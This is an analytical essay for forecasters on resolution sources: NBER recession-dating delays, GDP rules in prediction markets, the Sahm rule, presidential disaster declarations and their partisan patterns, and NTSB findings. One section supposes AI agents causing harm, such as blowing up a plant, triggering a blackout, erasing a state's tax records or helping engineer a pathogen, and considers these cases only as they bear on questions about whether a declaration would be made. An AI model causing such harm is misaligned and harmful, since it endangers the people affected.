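The committee has announced six peaks and six troughs since 1980.

| Peak | Announced | Delay in months | Trough | Announced | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 22, 1992 | 21 |
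| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |

On average, NBER announces a peak 7.3 months after it occurs and a trough 15.2 months after. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) gives a delay of 6.3 months for the start of a recession, because NBER counts the month after the peak as the recession's first month. This convention could also make the year in which a recession began ambiguous. The economy peaked in December 2007, so the first month of the recession was January 2008, but NBER's list describes the December peak as the recession's beginning.

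Many forecasting questions close on December 31. For these six recessions, a question on whether the committee would announce by the end of the year that a recession had begun that year would have resolved Yes in 1980, 2001 and 2020, and No in 1981, 1990 and 2007. The announcement of the 1981 recession came six days after the deadline.

The delays also give a rough value for s, the chance that the committee announces a recession in time if one begins. If a peak is equally likely in any month of the year and each of the six past delays is equally likely to recur, s depends on how long the question stays open.

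| Deadline for the announcement | Chance that it comes in time |
|---|---|
| December 31 of the same year | 39% |
| End of the following January | 47% |
| End of the following March | 64% |
| End of the following June | 85% |
| December 31 of the following year | 100% |

The last figure only means that no delay has exceeded 12 months, and six cases cannot rule out a longer one. The first figure is still low enough to change a forecast substantially. NBER has dated 12 recessions since 1947, so one begins in about 15% of years. A forecaster starting from that base rate should give about 6% to a question that requires a recession to begin and be announced in the same calendar year. The Manifold author who chose NBER for 2025 acknowledged that the question's closing date left NBER no realistic chance to announce a recession that began on, say, December 15.

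Delay is a worse problem for questions about the end of a recession. The same method gives only about a 6% chance that the committee will announce a trough by the end of the calendar year in which it occurs. Tamay (2019), in *How many months will the economic contraction last?*, asked Metaculus forecasters about the length of the next American recession. The question closed in September 2020, five months after the trough, but resolved ten months later, when the committee made its announcement on July 19, 2021. The answer was two months, against a community forecast of 6.77 months.

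### The two negative quarters of 2022

In the spring of 2022 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that estimates GDP, reported that GDP had fallen in the first quarter. On July 28 it reported that GDP had fallen in the second quarter as well. Journalists often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, so some commentators announced that one had begun. The Biden administration argued that the definition was broader than that, and its critics accused it of changing the meaning of the word. Frankel's *Business Cycle Dating Committee* links to an article he published a week before the second-quarter figures came out, arguing that they would not mean the country was in recession.

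The committee's rules supported him. NBER rejects the two-quarter definition because it considers more than GDP, gives GDI the same weight as GDP, relies mainly on monthly figures, and requires a significant decline. GDP could fall slightly in two consecutive quarters without a recession. Employers were also adding jobs quickly in the first half of 2022. The committee announced no peak that year, and in June 2026 the latest peak on its list was still February 2020.

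The quarrel was based on estimates that GDP had fallen twice. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), published on September 26, revised the estimate for the second quarter of 2022 from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3%, both at annual rates. It was the only quarter from 2019 to 2023 in which the direction changed, and the revision of 0.9 percentage points was three times the average for those quarters. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the episode "a statistical illusion". Ben Casselman of the *New York Times* wrote, "Turns out it never happened," as quoted by the financial writer Sam Ro.

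By then Polymarket had long since settled its questions. One was on whether the next recession would happen by the first quarter of 2022, though a single quarter of falling GDP in late 2021 or early 2022 was enough for a Yes. An archived copy of Orrery's *Will the next recession in the US happen by Q1 2022?* shows that it resolved Yes. Traders had bet only $15,600 on it. Another was on whether there would be a recession in the second quarter. According to its wording, which the market-data site Struct reproduces, GDP had already fallen by 1.5% in the first quarter, so another fall would put the country in recession. Only BEA's first estimate counted, not later revisions. Orrery's *Will there be a recession in Q2 of 2022?* shows the Yes side at 100 cents on the dollar.

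Manifold's *Did the US officially enter a recession in 2022?* would resolve Yes only if the NBER announced by the end of 2023 that a peak had occurred in 2022. It resolved No. Metaculus' question on whether a recession would begin before 2023 also resolved No.

| Rule for a recession in 2022 | Result on the first GDP figures | Result on the revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of falling GDP | Yes | Yes |
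| Two consecutive quarters of falling GDP | Yes | No |
| The committee announces a peak | No | No |
| Two consecutive quarters or the committee | Yes | No |

By the committee's definition of a recession, every rule that used GDP triggered falsely in 2022. The two-quarter rule also missed the recession that the committee dated from March to November 2001, because GDP did not fall for two consecutive quarters that year.

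The revision didn't make the Polymarket result wrong under the market's own rules, because the author had included a clause specifying which estimate would count. Without that clause, a trader could have argued in 2024 that the platform owed money to the losing side. With it, the platform can settle for good whether BEA initially reported a fall, but not whether one occurred.

### Questions that wait for the committee

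An author who relies on the committee to resolve a question has to decide how long to wait for an announcement before resolving it No. Manifold's *Did the US enter a recession before the end of 2024?* covered recessions that began in 2023 or 2024 and gave the committee until the end of 2025 to announce one, which allowed for even the longest delay on record for a peak. Its author also set up a quicker question that would resolve according to the main question's market price at the end of 2024. That price measures what traders believed, though, and someone with a large stake in the second question could move it to win their bet.

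Metaculus leaves even more time. Two of its recession questions allow two years between the end of forecasting and the final resolution, twice the NBER's longest delay in announcing a peak. *Will the US enter a recession before the following dates?* (2022) had 462 forecasters, closed on December 31, 2024, and is due to finish resolving in January 2027. In October 2025 the parts on a recession before 2024 and before 2025 were still unresolved, with forecasts of 20% and 5%, although a recession before 2025 cannot be less likely than one before 2024. This is probably because the two forecasts stopped on different dates, and by the later date forecasters had seen another year without a recession. *Will a recession begin in the United States in the following years?* (2024) accepts forecasts until the end of 2029 and will not finish resolving until January 2032.

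Even a question tied to the committee can run into a dispute over dates. Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on events, runs a market on the quarter in which the next recession will start. The committee dated the last monthly peak to February 2020 but the quarterly peak to the fourth quarter of 2019, because quarterly activity was highest then. Traders who had bet on either the fourth quarter of 2019 or the first quarter of 2020 could have cited NBER in support. In April 2025 Kalshi clarified that only the quarter on NBER's list would count, regardless of the monthly date (Solflare's *When will the next US recession start?*). Kalshi also bars employees of its source agencies from trading, which is sensible when a small committee can decide a market's result at a meeting.

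### Questions that count quarters

Kalshi's definition of a recession has changed more than once. In Kalshi's *Rule 40.2 New Contract Submission* (2021), a filing to its federal regulator, the contract titled "Will there be a recession?" paid out if GDP fell in any one of four quarters. Under that rule, the fall in GDP in the first quarter of 2022 alone would have been enough. A later contract required two consecutive quarters of decline and had the ticker *NBERRECSS*, although NBER had no part in settling it. Kalshi's glossary defines a recession as one quarter of decline and attributes the two-quarter definition to NBER, which has explained why it rejects that definition.

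The next problem is which GDP figure to use. BEA publishes an advance estimate about four weeks after a quarter ends, then a second and a third estimate over the following two months. Every September it publishes an annual update that can reach back five years. Frankel, in *How to forecast a recession*, warns that the revisions are too large for anyone to rely on the first figures in real time. The platforms have chosen differently:

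- Kalshi's *NBERRECSS* contract used the most recent estimate for each quarter at expiration and ignored later revisions.
- Kalshi's market for 2027 uses the advance estimate for every quarter (Robinhood's *Recession in 2027*).
- Good Judgment Open's *Will the US experience two consecutive quarters of negative real GDP growth?* (2025) uses the third estimate, except for the final quarter, for which it uses the advance estimate.
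- ForecastEx, another exchange, uses the "final reads" of GDP and states that it does not need a declaration from NBER, as Interactive Brokers (2026) explains.

These differences can change how a question resolves. Suppose BEA first reports growth of 0.1% for a quarter, later lowers it to −0.2%, and then reports −0.5% for the next quarter. The question would resolve Yes under a rule that uses the most recent estimates, which show two falls, but No under a rule that uses only advance estimates, which show one. The rules of Manifold's *Will the US enter a recession by first half of 2025?* allowed a provisional result on the first estimate and a final one on the third. They also covered what would happen if BEA changed its publication schedule.

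None of these choices would have prevented the reversal over 2022. The third estimate for the second quarter, published that September, was still negative, and the revision came two years later. A question would have to stay open for five years to be safe from annual updates, which is longer than the committee has ever taken. The mechanical rule gives a quick answer only because its author agrees to ignore later corrections.

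A rule that depends on a government statistic can fail if the government publishes it late. Under Kalshi's *NBERRECSS* terms, the contract expires no later than one week after the scheduled release of the last quarter's advance GDP estimate. If a government shutdown delayed that release by two weeks, the contract would expire without the figure and would presumably pay the No side, even if GDP had fallen. Kalshi reserves the right to review an outcome or name another source, but that gives the decision back to the exchange.

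Kalshi's titles can mislead as well. The rules of Kalshi's *Recession this year?*, which traded about $2.3 million, covered two consecutive negative quarters "in 2024 or 2025". Including 2024 allowed its last quarter to pair with the first quarter of 2025. A literal reader could also have counted a pair entirely within 2024, which an ordinary reader would not call a recession this year. The market for 2027 has a better window, from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the fourth quarter of 2027, and Kalshi states that a pair across the new year counts. In BEA's first reports for 2024 and 2025, GDP never fell twice in a row, so the earlier market's rule gave a No under either reading.

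### Questions that accept either

Polymarket moved to a combined rule. Its market on a recession by the end of 2026 resolves Yes if GDP falls in two consecutive quarters between the second quarter of 2025 and the end of 2026. It also resolves Yes if NBER announces that a recession occurred in 2025 or 2026, provided the announcement comes before BEA's advance estimate for the last quarter of 2026, normally due in late January (Struct).

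A count of quarters would have missed the 2001 recession, but an either-or rule catches recessions like it because the committee announced the peak in November of that year. The either-or rule also keeps every false trigger of the two-quarter rule, so a question using it would have resolved Yes in 2022. Question writers who worry more about false triggers than about missed recessions could require both conditions, but they would then have to accept the committee's delay.

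A combined rule is longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. The rules on Betapoly (2025), a site that mirrors Polymarket's questions, keep the market open into January if the figure for the third quarter of *2025* is negative on December 31, 2026, and then resolve it Yes if GDP also fell in the fourth quarter of 2026. Those two quarters are more than a year apart, so the author almost certainly meant the third quarter of 2026 and had adapted the rules from the previous year's market. Good Judgment Open's question similarly labels the fourth quarter of 2026 "Q4 2024" in brackets. Each mistake has an obvious correction, but if the result were close, someone who had bet on the literal wording would have a reason to insist on it. On Polymarket, token holders could end up voting on the dispute.

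In April 2025, the Econbrowser post *"Recession" Odds* (2025) noted that recession contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket had almost the same price, and asked whether bettors understood the difference between them. Kalshi's contract paid only if there were two negative quarters of GDP growth, while Polymarket's paid on either that or an NBER announcement. The prices were also similar in early 2026, when Econbrowser's *Betting on Recession 2026* put both at about 32%. Polymarket's contract had to be at least as likely to pay as Kalshi's, but it may have been only slightly more likely. The NBER condition would matter only if a recession lacked two negative quarters and the committee announced it before the end of January. Such recessions are rare, and for one that begins in the contract's final year, the chance of an announcement in time is about 47%. Well-informed traders might therefore have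 produced similar prices too, so the evidence doesn't show whether traders had read the rules.

By August 2026 the price for a recession in 2026 on Kalshi had fallen to 7 cents (Robinhood's *Recession this year?*). This implies a 7% chance that BEA will report two consecutive quarterly falls in GDP by early 2027, which is different from the chance of a recession. A recession that began in November 2026, for example, would barely affect the price.

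### The Sahm rule as a faster substitute

Claudia Sahm, a former economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed her rule in 2019 as a trigger for sending money to households early in a recession. It takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and compares it with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. If the rate has risen by at least half a percentage point, the rule indicates a recession. In symbols, where Ū is the three-month average,

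Ūₜ − min(Ūₜ₋₁, …, Ūₜ₋₁₂) ≥ 0.5

The rule is attractive to question writers because anyone can calculate it from the unemployment rate. The government normally publishes that rate within about a week of the end of the month, much sooner than GDP, and revises it only slightly. The rule had also triggered in every recession since 1970.

In the summer of 2024 the Sahm rule triggered without a recession. Unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.6%, so the rise was 0.53 points, just above the rule's threshold of 0.5. Sahm said at the time that she did not think a recession had begun, because some of the increase came from more people entering the workforce. Nearly two years later the committee had still not dated a peak after February 2020. A question that used the Sahm rule to determine whether a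 recession had begun would clearly have resolved wrongly.

People even disagreed about whether the rule had triggered. In *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), the economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez blamed this on its single threshold, since a rise of 0.49 points and one of 0.51 points mean almost the same thing for the economy. They proposed an indicator that uses the smaller of two changes, the rise in unemployment and the fall in job vacancies, with two thresholds. Below 0.3 points it gives no sign of a recession, and above 0.8 points a recession has certainly started. Between them the probability rises in a straight line. In August 2024 the indicator stood at 0.54, so the probability was

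(0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 48%

Michaillat and Saez found that their rule detects recessions earlier than the Sahm rule, and elsewhere in the paper they refer to "the current recession" as if it had begun. The 48% probability is easier to defend, since an event with that probability fails to happen about half the time. But a platform cannot resolve a yes-or-no question as 48%, so the question's author would still have to choose a threshold and accept that some cases will fall close to it.

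Unemployment also doesn't match the committee's idea of a recession, which is a fall in activity. It can rise while activity is growing, if growth is too slow to employ everyone who wants to work. It rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% in December, the month of the peak, while the economy was still expanding by the committee's dating. After the trough of March 1991 it kept rising for 15 months. Using the unemployment rate to resolve a question about when a recession ended could therefore give a date more than a year too late.

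The Sahm rule is best for questions about unemployment itself. A question writer who wants a quick indication of a recession can ask whether the rule will trigger by a given date, and name the rule in the title. The writer can ask separately whether the committee will date a peak, and keep that question open for at least a year longer. In early 2024, a forecaster could have correctly predicted both that unemployment would rise by half a point and that no recession would follow.

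## Presidential declarations of major disaster in the United States

American presidents declare dozens of major disasters every year, while NBER's committee has dated six recessions since 1980. Forecasters therefore have many more disaster declarations to learn from, each with a number and a date. However, the President may refuse a declaration for any reason. Since 2025 Donald Trump has turned down many requests from states whose damage met the federal government's standard, so the number of declarations depends on his policy as well as on the weather.

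### From the damage to the decision

The President declares major disasters under the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act, a 1974 law that Congress amended and renamed in 1988. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises the President and manages the aid. As FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared* explains, state and federal officials first inspect the damage together. A governor who concludes that the state cannot cope alone then asks the President for a declaration, normally within 30 days of the event. The governor must also put the state's emergency plan into effect and promise that the state will pay its share of the costs, usually 25%. After an obviously catastrophic event, a governor can ask before the inspection is finished. A tribal government can make its own request.

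FEMA then evaluates the request. For damage to roads, buildings and other public property, it divides the estimated cost by the state's population and compares the result with an indicator that it adjusts every year for inflation. Since October 1, 2026, the indicator has been $2.01 per person, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*, so a state of ten million people reaches it with $20.1 million of damage. FEMA also considers insurance, other recent disasters and whether the damage is concentrated in a few places. When a governor requests help for households, it looks at uninsured losses, casualties and the state's finances.

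FEMA has another indicator with almost the same name, which its *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets at $189 per person. FEMA uses it to decide whether to recommend raising the federal share of costs from 75% to as much as 90%. A question that mentions only "the statewide per capita indicator" could refer to either figure.

The President does not have to follow the indicator or FEMA's advice. In November 2026 a member of Congress asked FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, why Illinois had received nothing although it met his agency's requirements. "The entirety of the Stafford Act declarations are at his discretion," Hamilton replied, according to NPR Illinois' *Trump administration denies Illinois' appeal for disaster relief from August storms* (2026). A president can also declare a major disaster when the damage is below the indicator.

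After a refusal, the governor has 30 days to appeal, but the appeal goes back to the same administration. Courts offer little help. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about the closure of a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the President's discretion. The Stafford Act also shields the federal government from claims over its discretionary decisions. Because *Dalton* concerned claims under statutes, a state might still argue that a refusal violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing the state's residents for how they voted.

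Presidential declarations are useful to question writers because one official's act settles the matter, as with the WHO Director-General's decision on a PHEIC, and a court is unlikely to reverse it later. But a question that closes before a denied request is appealed could resolve No on a disaster that the President later declares.

### Natural catastrophes, and any fire, flood or explosion

The U.S. Code defines a major disaster as either "any natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane, earthquake, snowstorm or drought, or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". In either case, the President must also determine that the damage is severe enough to warrant federal help to supplement what states, local governments and relief organisations can provide.

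The term "emergency" is much broader than "major disaster" and covers any occasion on which the President determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or public health, or reduce the threat of a catastrophe. Emergency aid is more limited. It mostly pays for debris removal and protective measures, not permanent repairs, and the President must report to Congress if it exceeds $5 million. The President can declare an emergency before a hurricane arrives, so a declaration doesn't prove that a disaster happened. The President can also act without a governor's request if the federal government has primary responsibility for the emergency.

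Until 1988, the definitions of a major disaster and an emergency both ended with the words "other catastrophe". President Carter used the emergency provision for chemical waste at Love Canal in New York and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), these decisions caused controversy over whether the law covered catastrophes that were not natural. In 1988, Congress narrowed the definition of a major disaster by removing the words "other catastrophe". It also removed them from the definition of an emergency, but made that definition open-ended.

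The table shows how presidents have treated cases near the edge of these definitions.

| Event | President's decision |
|---|---|
| Love Canal chemical waste, 1978 | Emergency |
| Heat wave, 1980 | Major disaster refused for Missouri |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Emergency refused |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | Emergency, then major disaster |
| Explosion of TWA Flight 800, 1996 | Major disaster refused |
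| Lead in Flint's water, 2016 | Emergency; major disaster refused |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Major disaster in every state |
| East Palestine derailment, 2023 | No declaration |

In 2014, officials in Flint, Michigan, switched the city's water source without treating the water properly, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. Governor Rick Snyder asked for a major disaster declaration in January 2016. Two days later, President Obama declared an emergency but refused to declare a major disaster, because the contamination had not come from a natural catastrophe, a fire, a flood or an explosion. Snyder appealed and lost. Journalists often use "disaster declaration" for both kinds of declaration, so a question on whether the President would "declare a disaster" in Flint could have resolved either way.

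COVID-19 fit the wording more easily. The list of natural catastrophes does not mention disease, but the word "including" before it suggests that the list is incomplete. Trump declared the first major disaster for the pandemic, in New York, on March 20, 2020, and by April 11 he had declared one in every state.

Extreme heat is at least as natural as a pandemic, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it has historically not received declarations. The 1980 heat wave killed more than a thousand people, yet President Carter refused Missouri's request for a declaration. One likely reason extreme heat has not received declarations is that FEMA's indicator measures the cost of damage to public property, and heat leaves most roads and buildings standing.

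A president doesn't have to declare a major disaster even when an event clearly fits the definition. Clinton declared one after a bomb destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City, but he refused New York's request after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. The plane exploded over the sea, which presumably left the state with much less to repair.

The 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, was a closer case. Some of the cars, which carried vinyl chloride and other chemicals, burned for days after the February accident, so the fire could arguably have qualified. Governor Mike DeWine asked for a declaration in July. President Biden appointed a federal coordinator in September instead and never approved the request. The railway was legally responsible for much of the cost, which made it harder to show that the damage was beyond the state's means.

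### Which AI-caused harms could qualify

If an AI system blew up a chemical plant or set fire to a city, the President could declare a major disaster, because the law covers fires and explosions whatever their cause. He probably could not if it poisoned a reservoir, even if as many people died. The nearest precedent is the water contamination in Flint, for which the President declared only an emergency.

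Whether the President could declare a major disaster after a failure of the electricity grid would depend on the cause. When a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans in February 2021, President Biden was able to declare a major disaster because the storm was natural. When a blackout spread across the Northeast and Midwest in August 2003, President George W. Bush declared emergencies rather than major disasters in New York and other affected states. One cause of that blackout was a software fault in an Ohio utility's alarm system. A blackout caused by an AI agent would be more like the one in 2003. If it led to large fires, the President could declare a major disaster because of the fires.

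An engineered epidemic is harder to classify. The virus would spread as COVID-19 did, but a lawyer could argue that the catastrophe wasn't natural because someone had designed the pathogen with the help of AI. The President would probably have to decide before anyone knew where the virus came from. Trump made the COVID-19 declarations within weeks, and scientists were still arguing about the origin of that virus years later. An attack that investigators recognised at once would fit the definition less well. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, led to no declaration, though an attack that small might not have qualified on any reading.

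The case for a declaration is weakest when the loss is purely financial or digital. Suppose an AI agent erased a state's tax records or set off a market crash that cost households billions of dollars. Neither event would involve a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion, as the definition of a major disaster requires. The President could try to call it an emergency, since the definition of an emergency includes protecting property, but emergency aid such as debris removal would not restore data or savings. In the late 1990s FEMA helped prepare for the computer failures feared in the year 2000 without a declaration.

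Whatever the President declared, FEMA would record the incident as, say, a fire or an explosion, and the declaration would not establish that an AI system had caused it. The Stafford Act has no category for AI incidents, though some proposals would give officials emergency powers written for AI.

Another problem is that a declaration can require relatively little damage. The New Republic's *Trump Approves Disaster Relief* reported that Trump approved $3 million for storm damage in North Dakota in October 2025. As with a PHEIC, the question would also need a threshold for harm.

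### How much politics affects the decision

Economists and political scientists have long suspected that presidents favour some states when declaring disasters. Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel (2003) compared declarations and FEMA spending across states in the 1990s. They found that presidents declared disasters at a higher rate in states that mattered to them politically, and that FEMA spent more in states with members on the congressional committees that oversaw it. They estimated that nearly half of all disaster relief was due to politics rather than need. Andrew Reeves (2011) studied declarations from 1981 to 2004 and found that a highly competitive state could expect about twice as many as an uncompetitive one. This pattern began after the 1988 law widened the President's powers. He also estimated that a declaration gained a president more than one percentage point in that state's vote.

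The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Disaster Declaration Process* (2014) says that claims of political favoritism in declarations usually fail to consider the natural events behind the requests. The number of declarations in a state depends on its weather and its governor's willingness to ask, as well as on the President. Since 2011, according to an Associated Press count in The Independent's *Who gets more disaster aid?*, the 27 states that had Republican governors in early 2025 had received 475 declarations, about 18 per state, and the 23 with Democratic governors had received 320, about 14 per state. Two Democratic presidents made many of those declarations, so the gap is probably due in good part to where hurricanes and tornadoes strike. A researcher can adjust for damage, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well damage is measured.

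More recent studies calculate the share of requests that the President approved, so a state with more storms can have more declarations without a higher approval rate. The Associated Press analysed FEMA data since 1989 in WTOP's *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* (2026). UA.News' *Trump approved 90% of Republican states’ aid requests* reported an analysis by Andrew Rumbach of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, who grouped states by the 2024 vote. Frank's *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states* (2026) summarised a POLITICO comparison limited to states where one party held the governorship and both Senate seats.

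| How the analysts grouped states in Trump's second term | Republican side approved | Democratic side approved |
|---|---|---|
| Party of the governor | 80% | about 60% |
| Winner of the state in 2024 | about 84% | about 42% |
| Party of the governor and both senators | 89% | 23% |

The gap is widest between the most partisan states, partly because that comparison leaves out the states in between. Michigan and Wisconsin, for example, have Democratic governors but voted for Trump in 2024, and he approved aid for both in July 2026. Cases like these may be why a state's vote separates approvals from refusals better than its governor's party does. Earlier presidential terms show no comparable gap. In Obama's second term, the approval rate was the same for states that had voted for and against him, and in Trump's first term, it was higher for states that had voted against him.

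An approval rate doesn't show whether the requests were equally strong, but some evidence on damage is available. In July 2026 Trump refused requests from New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island after a February snowstorm. Frank reported that FEMA had documented $84.4 million of damage in New Jersey, against a threshold of about $18.5 million, and that the other three states had also exceeded their thresholds. The same week, Trump approved $8.6 million for Louisiana, which had barely reached its threshold.

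Storms in August 2026 allow an even closer comparison because they hit both Illinois and Indiana. Trump approved Indiana's request but refused the one from Illinois, which later put its eligible costs at $43 million, above the $24.9 million standard. All three Republicans in the Illinois congressional delegation had supported the state's request, according to NPR Illinois' *Trump administration denies Illinois’ request for disaster relief* (2026).

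The White House denies politicising the decisions and says the refusals came from reviewing requests more thoroughly than earlier administrations did. FEMA told Frank that snowstorm damage must be "genuinely extraordinary" and that East Coast states should generally manage major snowstorms themselves. That would explain the four refusals in July, but not why Illinois and Indiana got different answers after the same storms. Trump has also made political remarks while approving aid, writing in his October 2025 announcement for Alaska that he had won the state "BIG" three times. A forecaster doesn't have to settle his motives, however, because a state's 2024 vote predicts the decision whatever they are.

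### Refusals, delays and new rules

Trump has also taken longer to decide. In the Associated Press analysis, approval of a request took an average of a month and a half in his second term, about three weeks in his first term and under Biden, and less than two weeks under the four presidents before them. Governors need several weeks to inspect the damage and write the request, so the whole process has often taken more than two months.

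A final refusal can take months. After storms began in Illinois on August 11, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker requested a declaration on September 15, and Trump refused the request on October 8. Pritzker appealed with higher damage figures, and the administration had refused the appeal by December 2, sixteen weeks after the first storm. FEMA's only explanation was that aid was "not warranted".

Many decisions grant only part of what a state requests. In September 2026 Trump approved aid for 20 Kentucky counties after floods in June but refused it for five others. Governor Andy Beshear appealed and lost. WEKU's *Trump denies Beshear's appeal for more FEMA aid after deadly June flooding* (2026) reports his complaint that federal officials had shortened the disaster period to five days, less than the National Weather Service had recognised, which reduced what the counties could claim. In Colorado,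 two floods struck the same area within two weeks of each other, and the state sent separate requests, one for $27 million of damage and another for at least $28 million. KSUT's *Trump partially denies Colorado’s requests for aid after historic floods* (2026) reports that Trump approved part of the first and refused all of the second. A town council member in one of the flooded counties thought the government should have treated the floods as one disaster. A question about the number of disasters in Colorado would have had to count declarations, which would have given one for these floods.

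The standard may change. In May 2026 a council that Trump had appointed to review FEMA recommended raising the damage indicator from $1.94 to $2.99, according to Texas Appleseed's *FEMA Review Council Report*. The council calculated that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the higher indicator, as WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reported.

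It also proposed basing the amount of aid on the physical conditions of an event, such as the category of a hurricane or the depth of rain. This would make declarations more predictable if presidents followed it. Software failures have no comparable physical measurements, so FEMA would have to create a separate measure for them or leave them to the President's judgement.

The administration could change the criteria for a declaration without Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). FEMA has proposed changes to the indicator several times and suspended them after criticism. Anyone forecasting declarations in 2027 or 2028 therefore also has to forecast the criteria. Eligibility doesn't guarantee a declaration either. In January 2026 Congress wrote into a spending law that snowstorms "shall be eligible" for relief, but Trump refused the four north-eastern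 requests six months later.

### FEMA's records and a question about the count

FEMA gives every declaration a number, with the prefix DR for major disasters and EM for emergencies, such as EM-3066 for Love Canal. It publishes a public, downloadable list that gives the state, the date of the declaration, the type and dates of the incident, and the counties covered. A forecaster can calculate a base rate from the list in minutes, and people who disagree about a resolution can check the same entry.

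The records can also show that no declaration was made. For its study of incidents without a declaration, the Congressional Research Service checked each candidate against FEMA's database.

News reports are less reliable than FEMA's record. CBS News' *President Trump denies FEMA help for Illinois after August storms* dates Trump's approval of Indiana's aid to August 15, while NPR Illinois dates it to August 25. In October 2026 NPR Illinois counted three refused requests from Illinois since the start of Trump's second term. In December it counted two, although he had by then also refused an appeal. Presidential announcements can be worse. In June Trump announced $416 million for Florida without specifying which disaster it was for. A question should name FEMA's record as its source and use the date of the declaration, not the date of the President's post about it.

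The official file has a separate row for each county or other area, so someone who counted rows instead of disaster numbers would count the Kentucky floods at least 20 times. The President also makes a separate declaration for each state, territory or tribe, so a hurricane that damages five states can add five to the total. COVID-19 added more than 50 in 2020.

Suppose forecasters are asked how many major disasters the President will declare in a year. By July 2026 Trump had approved about 65 requests and refused more than two dozen in roughly 18 months, or about 60 decisions a year. According to figures that UA.News attributes to *Fortune*, presidents refused an average of 15% of requests over the past two decades, and Trump refused 26% in 2025. The table applies both rates to 60 requests, with and without the council's higher indicator, on the assumption that the higher indicator would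 remove 29% of the declarations left after refusals.

| Share of requests refused | Current indicator | Higher indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 51 | 36 |
| 26% | 44 | 32 |

The count falls by more than a third, from 51 to 32, although the storms are the same. The figure of 32 is rough, because a president could still approve requests below the higher indicator and might have refused some of the excluded requests anyway. Governors might also stop making requests that they expect to be refused, so the refusal rate could drop while the number of declarations kept falling.

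Longer waits for approval also lower the year's count. If the average wait rises from three weeks to six and a half, about three declarations that would have come in December come in the following year instead. The count falls only in the year when the wait lengthens, but the drop could change the answer to a question with narrow ranges. For a question about weather, measurements such as the number of tornadoes are a better basis than declarations, and for a question about federal policy, the share of requests approved is more informative than the total.

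The same figures can be used to estimate s, the chance of a designation in time. If a disaster is equally likely on any day of a one-year question, the governor asks for help, and a decision takes two months in all, the decision comes in time for 83% of disaster dates. Multiplying this by Rumbach's approval rates gives an s of 70% in states Trump won in 2024 and 35% in states he lost. Both estimates are for ordinary requests, most of which are for a few tens of millions of dollars or less. A president would find it much harder to refuse a request after a disaster that killed thousands of people, provided it was a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion.

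## Probable-cause findings of the National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) spends a year or more determining why an accident happened, a question that a presidential disaster declaration leaves open. Whether the accident happened is seldom in doubt. The Board has ruled on several deaths involving automated cars. It usually divides responsibility among drivers, companies and machines, so the answer to "Did AI cause this death?" depends on how the question is worded.

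### An investigator that cannot regulate

Congress created the Board in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974, because it often had to criticise the Department's agencies. The most important of these is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules of American flying and runs air traffic control. The Board can only recommend changes. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), describes its legal task as establishing the "cause or probable cause" of accidents. The Board made 40 recommendations after two airline crashes, in 2001 and 2009, and Homendy has complained that the FAA took no action on 13 of them.

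The President appoints the Board's five members to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party.

The Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines and in commercial spaceflight. It may also investigate any other transportation accident that it considers catastrophic. Its remit would cover a train derailment caused by an AI system, but not the poisoning of a reservoir by one. The Board does not investigate every accident within its remit. It chooses which road crashes to investigate, and NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* has an appendix on required railroad and pipeline investigations that the Board has not completed. If nobody investigates a fatal crash, a question that depends on the Board's finding resolves No.

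The Board adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025. Senior staff approve most findings on small aircraft under authority the members have delegated to them, so a question about what "the NTSB determines" should specify whether findings the members did not vote on count.

### From the wreckage to a finding

The Board has only about 400 employees, so it uses outside experts. Under its party system, companies, unions and government agencies with relevant knowledge supply specialists, who work in groups led by the Board's investigators. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties help gather facts and may propose findings at the end, but they don't write the analysis.

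The argument for this system is that nobody knows an aircraft as well as the company that built it, but the same company may have to pay the victims' families, and its engineers can shape which facts the investigators see. The Board's main sanction is to expel a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to an investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published details of the crash and blamed the driver. Tesla said it had withdrawn by its own choice.

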